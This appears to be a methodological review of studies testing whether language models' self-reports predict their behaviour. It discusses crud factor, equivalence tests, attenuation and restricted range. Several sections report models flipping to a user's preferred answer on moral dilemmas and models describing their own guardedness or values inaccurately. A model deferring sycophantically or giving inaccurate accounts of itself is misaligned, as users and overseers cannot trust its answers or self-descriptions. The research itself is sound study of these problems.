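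Meehl's crud factor describes real correlations with real, if complicated, causes, so it is a mistake to call it noise. Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, found that researchers often cite the crud factor to discount tiny but significant effects, and that many misunderstand the idea. Their definition, which *The regression trap* quotes, refers to "real non-zero correlations" that arise because causal structures connect all the variables. If an r of .05 is crud, the correlation is real and may well appear again in new data, but it doesn't support one explanation over another.

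Meehl limited the argument to tests of explanatory theories. He exempted randomized experiments and purely predictive questions, such as whether a certain response to an inkblot test predicts suicide risk. A buyer who only wants to predict refusals can therefore ignore the crud factor, provided the correlation holds for new models. A developer who randomly assigns conversations to one of two system prompts can ignore it too. But a researcher can't ignore it when presenting an r of .05 as evidence that models know something about their own behaviour.

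### Estimating the background for AI models

All these figures come from people, whose traits are connected through genes, families and social class. AI models' scores have other shared causes. Longer answers tend to contain more of almost anything a grader can count, including caveats, apologies and mistakes. The format of an answer may affect several scores at once. Models trained on similar data may share several habits, and more capable models may both follow a questionnaire's instructions better and do better on the behavioural tests. Such causes can easily produce a very small correlation. For example, if the length of a model's answers correlates at .30 with its self-rated thoroughness and at .30 with a grader's score for caution, length alone creates a correlation of .09 between the two.

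Researchers can estimate this background by correlating the outcome with predictors that should be irrelevant to it. Suppose they are testing whether self-rated caution, averaged over 30 runs, correlates with refusals. Before looking at the refusals, they write 100 other statements for the model to rate, such as "I prefer mountains to beaches". They use the same scale and number of runs, then correlate each rating with refusals in the same way.

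If self-rated caution has an r of .05 and 40 of the 100 irrelevant ratings correlate at least that strongly in either direction, the .05 is no evidence that the model can judge its own caution. If only two of them do, general background correlation is unlikely to explain the result, although a more specific confounder still could.

Chance also contributes to the irrelevant correlations. With 25 models, half of them would be further from zero than about .14 even if there were no background, so researchers would learn little from the comparison. With 10,000 independent observations, that figure falls to about .007. Researchers can remove the contribution of chance by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the irrelevant correlations. If the irrelevant correlations have a standard deviation of .05 and each has a standard error of .01, the background has a standard deviation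 of √(.05² - .01²), or .049.

People may disagree about which predictors are irrelevant. "I enjoy taking risks" is plainly relevant, and including many statements like it would make the background look too large. The number of letters in a model's name is irrelevant, but it is so unlike a self-rating that it would probably make the background look too small. A hundred ratings may also reflect just a few general tendencies, such as agreeing with every statement, and would then contain less information than a hundred independent ratings.

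### Testing whether a correlation is too small to matter

If a correlation is almost never exactly zero, rejecting zero achieves little. *Everything Is Correlated* reprints a 1954 passage in which the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann wrote that we usually want to reject a hypothesis only if it is false "to an extent sufficient to matter." To do that, researchers have to decide on the smallest effect that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest.

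An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) defines its null hypothesis as the claim that the true effect lies outside the range from -Δ to Δ, where Δ is the smallest effect of interest. Rejecting this null hypothesis means concluding that the effect is negligible. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains how to do it with two one-sided tests. For a correlation, the steps are:

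1. Before seeing the data, choose the smallest correlation that would matter, for example .05 in either direction.
2. Test whether the true correlation could be -.05 or lower.
3. Test whether it could be .05 or higher.
4. If both tests reject at the 5% level, conclude that the true correlation lies between the two bounds.

Suppose a study finds r = .03 with 10,000 independent observations, so the standard error is .01. The estimate is eight standard errors above the lower bound of -.05, so the first test rejects easily. It is two standard errors below the upper bound of .05, so the second test also rejects, with a one-sided p-value of about .023.

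The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. It leaves 5% on each side, matching the two one-sided tests, and runs from about .014 to .046. The whole interval lies within the bounds, so the correlation is too small to matter by this standard, even though it is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. The table shows how other results would come out with the same bounds.

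| r | Independent observations | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Judged against bounds of ±.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .03 | 10,000 | .014 to .046 | Yes | Too small to matter |
| .01 | 10,000 | -.006 to .026 | No | Too small to matter |
| .05 | 10,000 | .034 to .066 | Yes | Undecided |
| .08 | 10,000 | .064 to .096 | Yes | Large enough to matter |
| .03 | 25 | -.31 to .36 | No | Undecided |

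*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* presents this as one kind of interval hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is a range of values instead of exactly zero. This prevents the problem Meehl described. As the sample grows, a background correlation of .02 will become more significant in an ordinary test, but it will also become clearer that the correlation is below .05.

If the true correlation is zero, the test needs about 3,400 independent observations for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within ±.05. If the true correlation is .03, it needs about 15,400. A study of 25 models cannot show this, because even an observed r of zero would have a 90% interval from -.34 to .34. Dependent responses also make the estimate less precise. If 10,000 responses carried only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the interval around .03 would run from about -.02 to .08, and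 the result would be inconclusive.

Researchers also have to choose the bounds before they see the result. Someone who already knows that the interval is .014 to .046 can set the bounds at ±.05 and call the correlation negligible, or set them at ±.04 and call the result undecided.

### Deriving the bound from a decision

A bound of .05 is as arbitrary as any verbal label unless there is a reason for it. *Effect Sizes* suggests a cost-benefit analysis. In an invented example, a buyer is choosing between two models and wants the more cautious one. Giving both models a questionnaire costs $16, and choosing the wrong model costs $1,000. Choosing at random is wrong half the time, so the questionnaire pays for itself only if it cuts the error rate by more than 1.6 percentage points, to below 48.4%. From the formula for the chance of a correct ordering, the break-even correlation is

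r = sin(π × cost of questionnaire / cost of a wrong choice)

with the angle in radians. Here it is .05. In the worked example above, even the top of the interval, .046, would save the buyer only about $15 per choice, so the questionnaire isn't worth $16. If a wrong choice cost $10,000, the break-even correlation would be only .005, and the same questionnaire would be a bargain.

This calculation assumes that every wrong choice loses the same amount. If the loss depends on the gap between the two models, the buyer can use the average improvement in the refusal rate instead. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, that improvement is about 5.6 points times r. If the questionnaire costs $20 and each point is worth $100, the break-even correlation is about .035.

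The bound can be much lower when the questionnaire is used to screen for rare behaviour. The developer in the earlier example can review only half of a million conversations, 1% of which contain a harmful act. Suppose it costs $10,000 to give the model a questionnaire in each setting where people use it, and so identify the half of conversations in which it describes itself as bold. If catching a harmful act is worth $20, reviewing that half has to catch 500 more acts than reviewing a random half to break even. The developer would then miss at most 45% of the harmful acts instead of 50%, which requires a correlation of about .01.

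With this bound, an r of .03 (interval .014 to .046) is large enough to matter. Using it would catch about 1,500 more acts, worth roughly $30,000.

A researcher who wants to know whether models have insight into their own behaviour has no such costs to compare. One option is to set the bound at the value that only 5% of the irrelevant predictors would exceed. If the background correlations are roughly normal around zero with a standard deviation of .049, that value is about .10. An r of .03 would then be far too small to support a claim of self-knowledge, even though the developer in the previous example would profit from it.

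## The case that weak correlations show models' self-reports to be poor guides

Some researchers conclude from the weak correlations that a model's description of itself is a poor guide to how it will act. Han and colleagues draw this conclusion from personality questionnaires made for people, and Contreras from one written for language models. But a strong link can also produce a weak correlation if the measures are noisy or the cases too similar. The argument therefore holds only if the studies could have detected a strong link.

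### Human questionnaires and five tests of behaviour

Han and colleagues gave 12 models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to a LLaMA model with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All had gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

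The behavioural tests measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy, overconfidence and consistency. For sycophancy, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a message from a user who preferred the opposite answer. The researchers counted how often it switched. For overconfidence, they compared the model's stated confidence in its answers to factual questions with its accuracy. They also asked for its confidence in the same answers a second time and checked whether the number had changed.

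The researchers used studies of people to set an expected direction for almost every pairing of trait and test. Agreeable people, for example, should be more sycophantic and take fewer risks. The researchers estimated the associations separately for each model. The percentages they report for each trait fit roughly 84 significant results in 350 tests (24%), with 44 of the 84 (52%) in the expected direction and 40 against it.

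If self-reports had no connection with behaviour, about 5% of the tests (17 or 18) should have been significant by chance. Treating related runs as independent could explain the excess, because it makes the calculated standard errors too small. If the true standard errors were about 1.7 times as large, 24% of the tests would be significant even with no association anywhere.

The other possibility is that many of the associations are real but change direction from one model to the next. The coefficient linking agreeableness to sycophancy was -10.5 among the six small models and 6.6 among the six large ones, and both were significant. Across all 12 models, it was 0.9 and not significant.

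On either explanation, the questionnaires are of little use to someone choosing a model. If all 84 associations had a strength of .40, with 44 in the expected direction and 40 in the opposite one, their average would be about .02. A buyer told that a model describes itself as agreeable would then have to test its behaviour to find out whether agreeableness makes this model more or less sycophantic.

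The 52% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It measures whether models resemble people, and a questionnaire could be useful even if they don't. If agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, a buyer could still predict sycophancy from agreeableness by reversing the relationship seen in people. The figure is also imprecise. Even if the 84 results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 42% to 63%.

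The general pattern also has exceptions. Models that reported more self-regulation were less overconfident, as is true of people, in the full sample and in both the LLaMA and Qwen families. Across all associations, significant or not, 68% of GPT-4o's and 82% of the largest Qwen model's matched the human direction. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance, and one such result among 12 models may be luck. But the small models all stayed near 50%, so the average may not apply to larger and newer models.

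### Too little variation to find a correlation

Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so the self-ratings in each analysis could differ only because of the system prompt, the temperature or chance. One of the three system prompts was empty, and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". None of these prompts seems likely to make a model much more agreeable. Instruction tuning had also reduced the variability of the self-ratings, by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation.

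Statisticians call this restricted range. Suppose a predictor has a correlation of r with an outcome in a varied group, and a study covers only part of that variation. Let u be the predictor's standard deviation in the study divided by its standard deviation in the varied group. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the study will find a correlation of

ur / √(1 - r² + u²r²)

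If the correlation is .40, halving the standard deviation of the self-report scores lowers it to .21, and cutting the standard deviation to a tenth lowers it to .04. Runs of a single model under three bland prompts could easily cover only a tenth of the variation across different models. A weak correlation among those runs is therefore poor evidence about whether a model that describes itself as much more agreeable than other models will behave differently from them.

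Another experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem by making the self-ratings vary widely. They instructed the models to play an agreeable character and compared the results with those from the ordinary prompts. They then calculated how well a self-rating or a behaviour score predicted whether the model had been given the instruction.

The coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was 3.95, which means that each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model was playing the character by about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only 1.03 and was not significant.

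Across three wordings of the instruction, the coefficient for agreeableness stayed between about 3.6 and 4.4, while the one for sycophancy ranged from -0.05 to 0.32. The highest sycophancy coefficient was significant, so that wording may have had a modest effect on behaviour. The result was similar for a character with strong self-regulation. The models rated themselves as more self-regulated but did not take significantly fewer risks.

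Restricted range can't explain these results, because the self-ratings changed a lot while behaviour hardly changed. A confounder can't easily explain them either, since the researchers decided which character the model played. But the instructions contained words describing the trait, and a model may repeat such words in a questionnaire without applying them to a moral dilemma. That makes its answers unreliable when it plays a character, but doesn't show how reliable they are when it doesn't. The researchers chose sycophancy and risk-taking because these had produced the most counterintuitive results earlier, so other behaviours might change more.

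In a plain-language summary published with the 2026 conference version, Han and colleagues conclude that models' statements about their personality are "not a reliable guide to their behavior". The evidence strongly supports this for broad human traits and for these tests, but it doesn't show whether models can report on behaviour that is known to be typical of them but not of people.

### A questionnaire written for language models

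Contreras set out to answer that question. If extraversion and neuroticism don't describe how language models differ, a questionnaire about those traits could fail even if models reported their own habits accurately. So he wrote his own statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

He used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and kept 100 statements in five scales. Besides guardedness and verbosity, mentioned above, the scales are responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment) and boldness (being original and opinionated).

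To observe behaviour, he wrote 20 everyday requests and had each of the 25 models answer every request five times. The requests invited a behaviour without demanding it. A request for restaurant recommendations, for instance, gives the model a chance to be opinionated. The human raters scored their subset of 300 answers on all five traits. Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each scored all 2,500 answers except those from its own developer's models.

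The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09 (95% interval -.07 to .18), while the average correlation between human ratings and the AI judges' ratings was .51 (.28 to .66). If the human ratings had been mostly noise, they could not have agreed with the judges so well. The models must have differed in ways that observers could see, and the self-reports mostly did not match those differences.

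Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of .40. When Contreras calculated the correlation separately for each of the 20 requests, it was positive for 13, and the average of .22 was significant. However, self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. Human ratings of verbosity had a correlation of .44 with the word count, so length does affect how verbose readers find a response. The self-reports may reflect padding, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, better than length.

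### How much measurement error could hide

Random measurement error weakens correlations, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance on average, but they increase both standard deviations. Since r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, it moves closer to zero. Even if the true correlation is 1, a study can expect to observe only the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of the true one.

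Contreras compared each model's self-reports from its first 15 runs with those from its last 15. The two sets of scores correlated at .965 or higher, so random error in the self-reports was negligible. Each model had a median of 37 human ratings. He repeatedly split them at random into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two averages across the 25 models. A full set of ratings is more reliable than half of one, so he converted the correlation between halves, h, to 2h/(1+h).

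The last column of the table shows, for each trait, the strongest true correlation consistent with the data if the reliabilities are right. This is the top of the 95% interval divided by the ceiling.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings (95% interval) | Human ratings with AI judges | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Corrected r | Top of interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
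| Responsiveness | .18 (-.21 to .46) | .59 | .47 | .68 | .26 | .67 |
| Deference | -.10 (-.54 to .23) | .25 | .31 | .55 | -.18 | .42 |
| Guardedness | -.14 (-.49 to .16) | .63 | .62 | .78 | -.18 | .21 |
| Boldness | .10 (-.33 to .47) | .55 | .50 | .70 | .14 | .67 |
| Verbosity | .40 (-.18 to .70) | .53 | .31 | .56 | .71 | above 1 |

A correlation near zero is informative when the ceiling is high and the interval excludes most of the values below it. Guardedness comes closest to meeting both conditions. If the true correlation were .50, a study with a ceiling of .78 should find about .39. The observed value of -.14 is roughly two and a half standard errors below that. So models that describe themselves as guarded are unlikely to be much more guarded than other models across these 20 requests.

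The observed correlation for boldness is also close to zero, but the data are consistent with a true correlation as high as .67. The same is true of responsiveness. With only 25 models, neither result can show that the self-reports are useless.

The average is more precise than the results for single traits. If all five traits had the same true correlation with behaviour, the upper limit of .18 for the average would correspond to a true correlation of about .28. Contreras can therefore rule out a strong link on average, though not trait by trait.

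The corrected values are very unstable. Dividing the interval for verbosity by its ceiling gives a range from about -.3 to more than 1, the highest possible correlation. The ceiling is uncertain too, because the reliability also comes from only 25 models. The corrected correlation would be .90 if the reliability of the verbosity ratings were .20 instead of .31, and .57 if it were .50. The corrected value of .71 therefore suggests that models' self-reports may contain some information about their verbosity, but it is too uncertain to show how much.

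A buyer wants to know how a model really behaves, so it makes sense to correct the correlation for the raters' errors. It doesn't make sense to correct for errors in the self-reports, because the buyer would have to use those as they are. In this study the distinction makes almost no difference, because the self-reports were so repeatable. If each self-report were a single answer to a single question, correcting for both kinds of error would make the self-reports look more useful than they were.

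### What the reliabilities leave out

The split into halves measures only some kinds of error. Both halves contain answers to the same 20 requests, so the reliability of .62 for guardedness doesn't show how similar the models' ranking would be with 20 different requests.

Contreras also repeated the analysis using only the four requests aimed at each trait. For guardedness, the correlation changed from -.14 to .35, with an interval from -.05 to .62. These scores rest on only six to nine ratings per model, and he treats the result as a hypothesis for later studies. The change still weakens the best evidence against self-reports, because unrelated requests, such as those for restaurant recommendations, may reveal little about a model's caution. But targeted requests didn't generally raise the correlations. For responsiveness, the correlation fell from .18 to -.42, and the average over the five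 traits was .01.

The result for guardedness has already changed once for a different reason, a scoring mistake. In an earlier version of the study, self-reported guardedness correlated positively with the human ratings. Contreras then found that he had not reversed the ratings for statements that described the opposite of the trait. When he corrected this, the positive correlation disappeared, but his overall conclusion stayed the same.

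A larger problem with the self-reports, which the reliabilities don't show, is that a model's position among the other models depends on the question format. Besides the agree-or-disagree statements, the questionnaire included 60 short scenarios in which the model chose one of four responses. The statements and scenarios covered the same kinds of behaviour but ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of -.07. This happened even though a model gives nearly the same answers when asked the same questions again.

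If the choice of format counts as measurement error, the reliability of the self-reports is close to zero, and they would be unlikely to predict anything. This is a reason not to rely on such a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that models lack information about their own behaviour. The questions may have been too general and too far removed from the situation in which the model acted.

Restricted range could also hide a link, most plausibly for deference. The models' average self-ratings for deference all lay between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale, so every model disagreed that it was deferential, and they differed only in how strongly. The standard deviation was 0.32 points, about half that for responsiveness. A more varied set of models might show a stronger correlation. But someone choosing among the models on sale faces the same narrow range, so the uncorrected correlation is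 the one that matters to them.

Self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the association with the AI judges' ratings. The difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (p = .042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits. If the difference is real, models' self-reports and AI judges' ratings may both reflect a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A researcher who checked self-reports only against AI judges' ratings could then mistake the resulting agreement for accuracy.

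Contreras recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on rated samples of its behaviour. This recommendation is better supported than his general conclusion that self-reports and behaviour are largely decoupled. It requires only that nobody has yet shown these self-reports to work, and a sample of 25 models is enough to support that.

### Ratings of internal states

Researchers also ask models to rate passing states, such as how happy they are. The AI developer Anthropic has used such ratings to assess its models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) checked ratings like these against measurements taken inside eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

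A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. To build a happiness probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions while instructed to be happy, and again while instructed to be sad. They subtracted the average sad activations from the average happy ones, adjusting for how much each number varied, to get a direction from sad to happy. The probe measures how far the activations at a given point in a conversation lie along that direction. The researchers made similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

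To check the probes, they pushed the activations in one direction or the other while the model was writing. An AI judge then had to pick the response that sounded happier, more interested and so on. Across the models and states, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 97%, with a median of 82%.

Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 on each state. They left these questions out of the conversation so the questions could not affect later turns. They measured the probe's reading over the response that preceded the question, and again at the point where the model began its answer.

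Before the question, the rating had a significant positive association with the probe in 13 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four states. In those 13, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .14. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, where the probe explained an average of 13.6%, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .37. Both averages overstate the typical association because they leave out the other combinations.

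Martorell and Bianchi also read the probe at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, with no rating question before it. The association there was close to zero, so the question made the difference, not the position in the text. The question also moved the probe's score by a median of about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. A rating question therefore seems to change the state it is meant to measure.

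Noise in the probe is unlikely to explain the weak association before the question. Probe scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of about .50, so if the errors at the two points are independent, the probe's reliability there should be at least about .50. The strongest average association between a rating and the probe at the start of the reply was .14, and correcting for a reliability of .50 would raise it only to about .20.

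The ratings depend partly on the activations. When the researchers pushed the activations towards happiness or another state while the model answered the question, the average rating for that state changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But the ratings were not very specific. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe, out of the four, in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking a probe at random would give 8. Models' ratings of their own state were also associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user's state as with their ratings of "the assistant".

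These results are about internal states, so the 2.0% doesn't add to the evidence about behaviour from Contreras's correlations. Martorell and Bianchi didn't test whether a model that rates itself as impulsive later acts more impulsively. A rating could match the probe perfectly without predicting behaviour. It could also predict behaviour without matching the probe, for example if a tense conversation both lowered the rating and made the next reply shorter.

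Martorell and Bianchi conclude that nobody should use a self-report to measure a state unless the report has been shown to track that state as it was before the question was asked. Their measurements make a good case for this but have limits. The probe reading taken after the question comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. The probes may also reflect the emotional tone of the text more than any state of the model. Martorell and Bianchi reply that a rating that doesn't even match the tone of the preceding response is a poor measure anyway.

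The experiments used one wording for each state and didn't let the models reason before answering. The models were also small compared with today's leading ones. Larger models might do better, but the association before the question didn't grow with size between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

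## The case that self-reports predict behaviour when question and setting match it

Most of the weak correlations come from general questions that a model answers in a different setting from the behaviour they are meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues thought this might explain the weakness, so they varied how specific the questions were and whether the model answered them in the same conversation as the behavioural test.

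### Questions about one behaviour

In people, broad traits such as agreeableness rarely correlate above about .20 with a single behaviour. A stated intention to do a specific thing correlates more strongly with doing it, at about .47 across many studies. Those studies test the theory of planned behaviour, in which an intention depends on a person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

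Kocielnik and colleagues wrote statements about attitude, pressure, control and intention for each of their four tests. Before the card game, for example, a model rated from 1 to 7 how far it agreed with "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". A second version of the questionnaire asked about a gain-seeking strategy instead. The other tests also had two versions:

- **Sycophancy.** As in Han and colleagues' test, a user disagrees with the model's answers to moral dilemmas, here 52 of them. The questionnaire asks about independent judgement or about deferring to the user when uncertain.
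- **Honesty.** The model twice rates its confidence in its answers to 30 factual questions. The questionnaire asks about calibrated confidence or about keeping confidence stable.
- **Implicit bias.** The model sorts words such as "peace" and "hostile" into social groups. The questionnaire asks about unbiased sorting or about fast, intuitive sorting.

The outcome was how well the model's behaviour fitted the strategy named in the questionnaire. The prompts contained no instruction for the model to act on its answers. Each model completed 27 settings with both versions, giving 54 observations for each correlation.

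The pooled correlations already mentioned, .25 over all four tests and .40 without implicit bias, come from questions and tests in the same conversation. The strongest association was between attitude and honesty, at .67. Intention correlated at .47 with sycophancy, .22 with play in the card game and -.59 with implicit bias. The researchers had expected a negative correlation for implicit bias, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Of the 77 separate correlations, 41 were significant in the predicted direction, compared with about two expected by chance.

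The broad personality questionnaire predicted behaviour far less well under the same conditions. Its correlations averaged .01 across models. Only three of the 88 were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of those three was in the expected direction.

### What a null result for one model means

A true correlation of .20 reaches significance in only about 30% of samples of 54. So the lack of a significant association between a model's stated intention and its play in the card game is only weak evidence about whether the model's self-reports are informative. With 11 models pooled, the same correlation would be significant more than 99% of the time if all the observations were independent.

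The broad questionnaire named no strategy and so needed only one version, which left about 27 observations per correlation and a 17% chance of detecting a true correlation of .20. If all 88 true correlations had been .20, about 15 should still have been significant. Only three were, so these trait scores almost certainly did not predict behaviour as well as human trait scores do.

Low reliability, rather than the breadth of the questions, may explain why the broad trait scores predicted behaviour so weakly. The researchers repeated the questionnaire in a second conversation with the same temperature, system prompt and random seed. Within a model, the two sets of trait scores had correlations of only .01 to .10, compared with .33 to .62 for the specific questions. A model's openness score was therefore little more than its usual score plus noise. With reliability between .01 and .10, a true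 correlation of .20 would appear as .02 to .06 even if behaviour were measured perfectly. The study's strongest correlations for broad traits were .06 and .07.

Kocielnik and colleagues reject noise as an explanation because answers within each trait scale agreed well with one another, at least when the models played characters. But answers that agree within one conversation can still change at random in the next.

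The character experiment is a fairer test of broad traits. The researchers put 30 short descriptions, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower", into the system prompt. Openness scores became much more repeatable, with a correlation of .61 between conversations. Within the same conversation, openness correlated at .21 with risk-taking, about what one would expect in people, but at -.08 with honesty. Broad traits still look like weak predictors in this experiment, but the comparison with the bland prompts exaggerates how much worse they are than specific questions.

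### Moving the questions to a separate conversation

A developer who gives a model a questionnaire before release wants to know how it will behave in conversations with users, which won't include the questionnaire. So the model has to answer the questions in one conversation and take the behavioural test in another. The table shows what happened to the correlations when Kocielnik and colleagues did this. The last two columns show how closely self-reports and behaviour in one arrangement matched those in the other.

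| Test (scale) | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match of self-reports | Match of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | .47 | -.07 | .59 | -.02 |
| Card game (intention) | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | -.59 | -.66 | .52 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the association disappeared. The self-reports were still fairly similar, but the behaviour was not. Three models (Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1) almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement, but gave in on at least three-quarters of the dilemmas without those questions.

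The association for honesty mostly held in separate conversations, but only a few models account for it. The correlation was .97 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen 235B and .86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For seven of the other eight models it was .15 or lower.

Across all four tests, only two of the 11 models kept a significantly positive correlation. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell slightly, from .75 to .65, and LLaMA 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen 235B fell from .72 to -.14 despite its strong result for honesty, and three other models also had significantly negative correlations. Averaging the 11 correlations with Fisher's z gives about .05, down from .25 in the same conversation. This average combines two strong positive correlations with nine that are close to zero or negative.

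### A shared cause, or a report that steers behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two explanations for a match between self-report and behaviour. Training may have given the model a stable disposition that influences both. Alternatively, the questionnaire may influence the behaviour, because the questions and the model's answers, such as an endorsement of independent judgement, are still in the context (the text the model takes in) when the test begins.

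The average levels of behaviour show how strong this second effect can be. The models switched to the user's answer in 0% of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, 43% after questions about deferring to the user, and 55% with no questionnaire. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.1 cards after the loss-averse questions, 18.9 after the gain-seeking ones, and 8.9 with no questionnaire, so most of the difference came from the gain-seeking questions. The questions hardly changed implicit bias.

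Even the broad personality questionnaire changed behaviour, although it mentions neither users' opinions nor cards. When it was in the context, the switching rate was 17% instead of 55%, and the models turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Yet its scores had almost no correlation with behaviour in the same conversations, so a questionnaire can affect behaviour a great deal without its scores predicting that behaviour.

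The researchers also compared how much the two versions of a questionnaire shifted ratings and behaviour. For sycophancy, behaviour shifted by 7.5 standard deviations and attitude ratings by only 0.9. For implicit bias, behaviour shifted by 0.7 and ratings by 3.0. The more the ratings shifted relative to behaviour, the stronger the association, positive or negative, was in separate conversations. That ordering fits the two explanations, but with only four tests, a random ordering would match it one time in 24.

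A questionnaire is useful before deployment only if it measures a stable disposition. If a developer asked a model about independent judgement and then tested it for sycophancy in the same conversation, its stated intentions would match its behaviour and it would seem safe. But when users raised a moral dilemma without asking those questions first, the model would often give in to them. The developer could put the questions in the system prompt to reduce sycophancy, but they would then be a treatment and would no longer predict behaviour.

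The 30 character descriptions made the self-reports more repeatable but did not consistently strengthen their correlation with behaviour in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation only rose from -.07 to .09. For honesty, it fell from .53 to .38, mainly because the models with the strongest associations lost some of them. None of the nine models without a positive association gained one. Noise in the self-reports therefore can't have been the main obstacle to a stronger correlation.

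### Whether a model may decline to choose

The answer options also affect how well statements match behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 models claim to value with what they choose. To get a stated ranking, they asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. To get a revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured some values over others. They then calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings for each model.

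When models had to pick a side every time, rho varied widely between them. The researchers then let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons, dropped those answers, and ranked the values by the rest. Rho rose across the models, from about .2 to about .7 for LLaMA 3.1 405B.

When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, rho fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some versions of one small Mistral model gave a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma, which left very few choices from which to rank their values. A ranking based on a handful of choices is mostly noise, so a rho near zero here doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values.

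The higher rho of .7 describes only the preferences that a model stated. Models gave neutral answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some gave almost no other kind of answer. The result is useful for someone who wants to know whether firm statements can be trusted, but someone who needs a prediction for every pair of values would get none for about half or more of the 120 pairs.

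A correlation calculated from sixteen values is also imprecise. The 95% interval around .7 runs from about .3 to .9, so the general rise across models is better evidence than any one model's correlation.

More capable models tended to have a higher rho when the protocol allowed neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons. Across 16 models with a capability score, the rank correlation between capability and rho was .58 (p = .02). The ordinary correlation was .42 and not significant, and the pattern did not appear under either of the other two protocols.

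Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. Rho rose modestly for a few small models but fell for many others, including all the Claude models, so a self-report in the context does not always steer behaviour. A list of 16 ranked values may be harder to apply to a dilemma than a single strategy is to a card game.

An earlier study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), also found uneven results. Stated preferences generally correlated robustly with behaviour, but the agreement was clearer in some conditions than others and held only for certain models.

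### Agreement between different measures of happiness

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) offers another kind of evidence for self-reports. The centre measured functional wellbeing, its term for behaving as though some experiences are good and others bad, whether or not the model is conscious. It argues that several measures of this agree with one another, and agree more in larger models.

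Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes two of the measures. The researchers inserted transcripts of conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them. In one measure, the model read two transcripts and chose the one that had made it happier or less sad. The researchers used many such choices to estimate a score for each conversation. In the other measure, the model read one transcript and rated how happy the conversation had made it feel, from 1 to 7.

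Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was .47. If scores are normally distributed, this means that when a model rates one conversation as happier than another, its choices will put them in the same order about 66% of the time. This association is much stronger than most between self-reports and behaviour, and too strong for random answers to fully explain.

The agreement between the two measures is less relevant to prediction than it looks, because both ask the model how happy a transcript made it. People asked "How tall are you?" and "Which of you two is taller?" would also give consistent answers, even if they were all wrong about their height. Williams argues that results like these do not distinguish something like pleasure from preferences, role-play or judgements about which experiences are pleasant. A model that only recognised which conversations sound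 pleasant could give matching answers to both questions.

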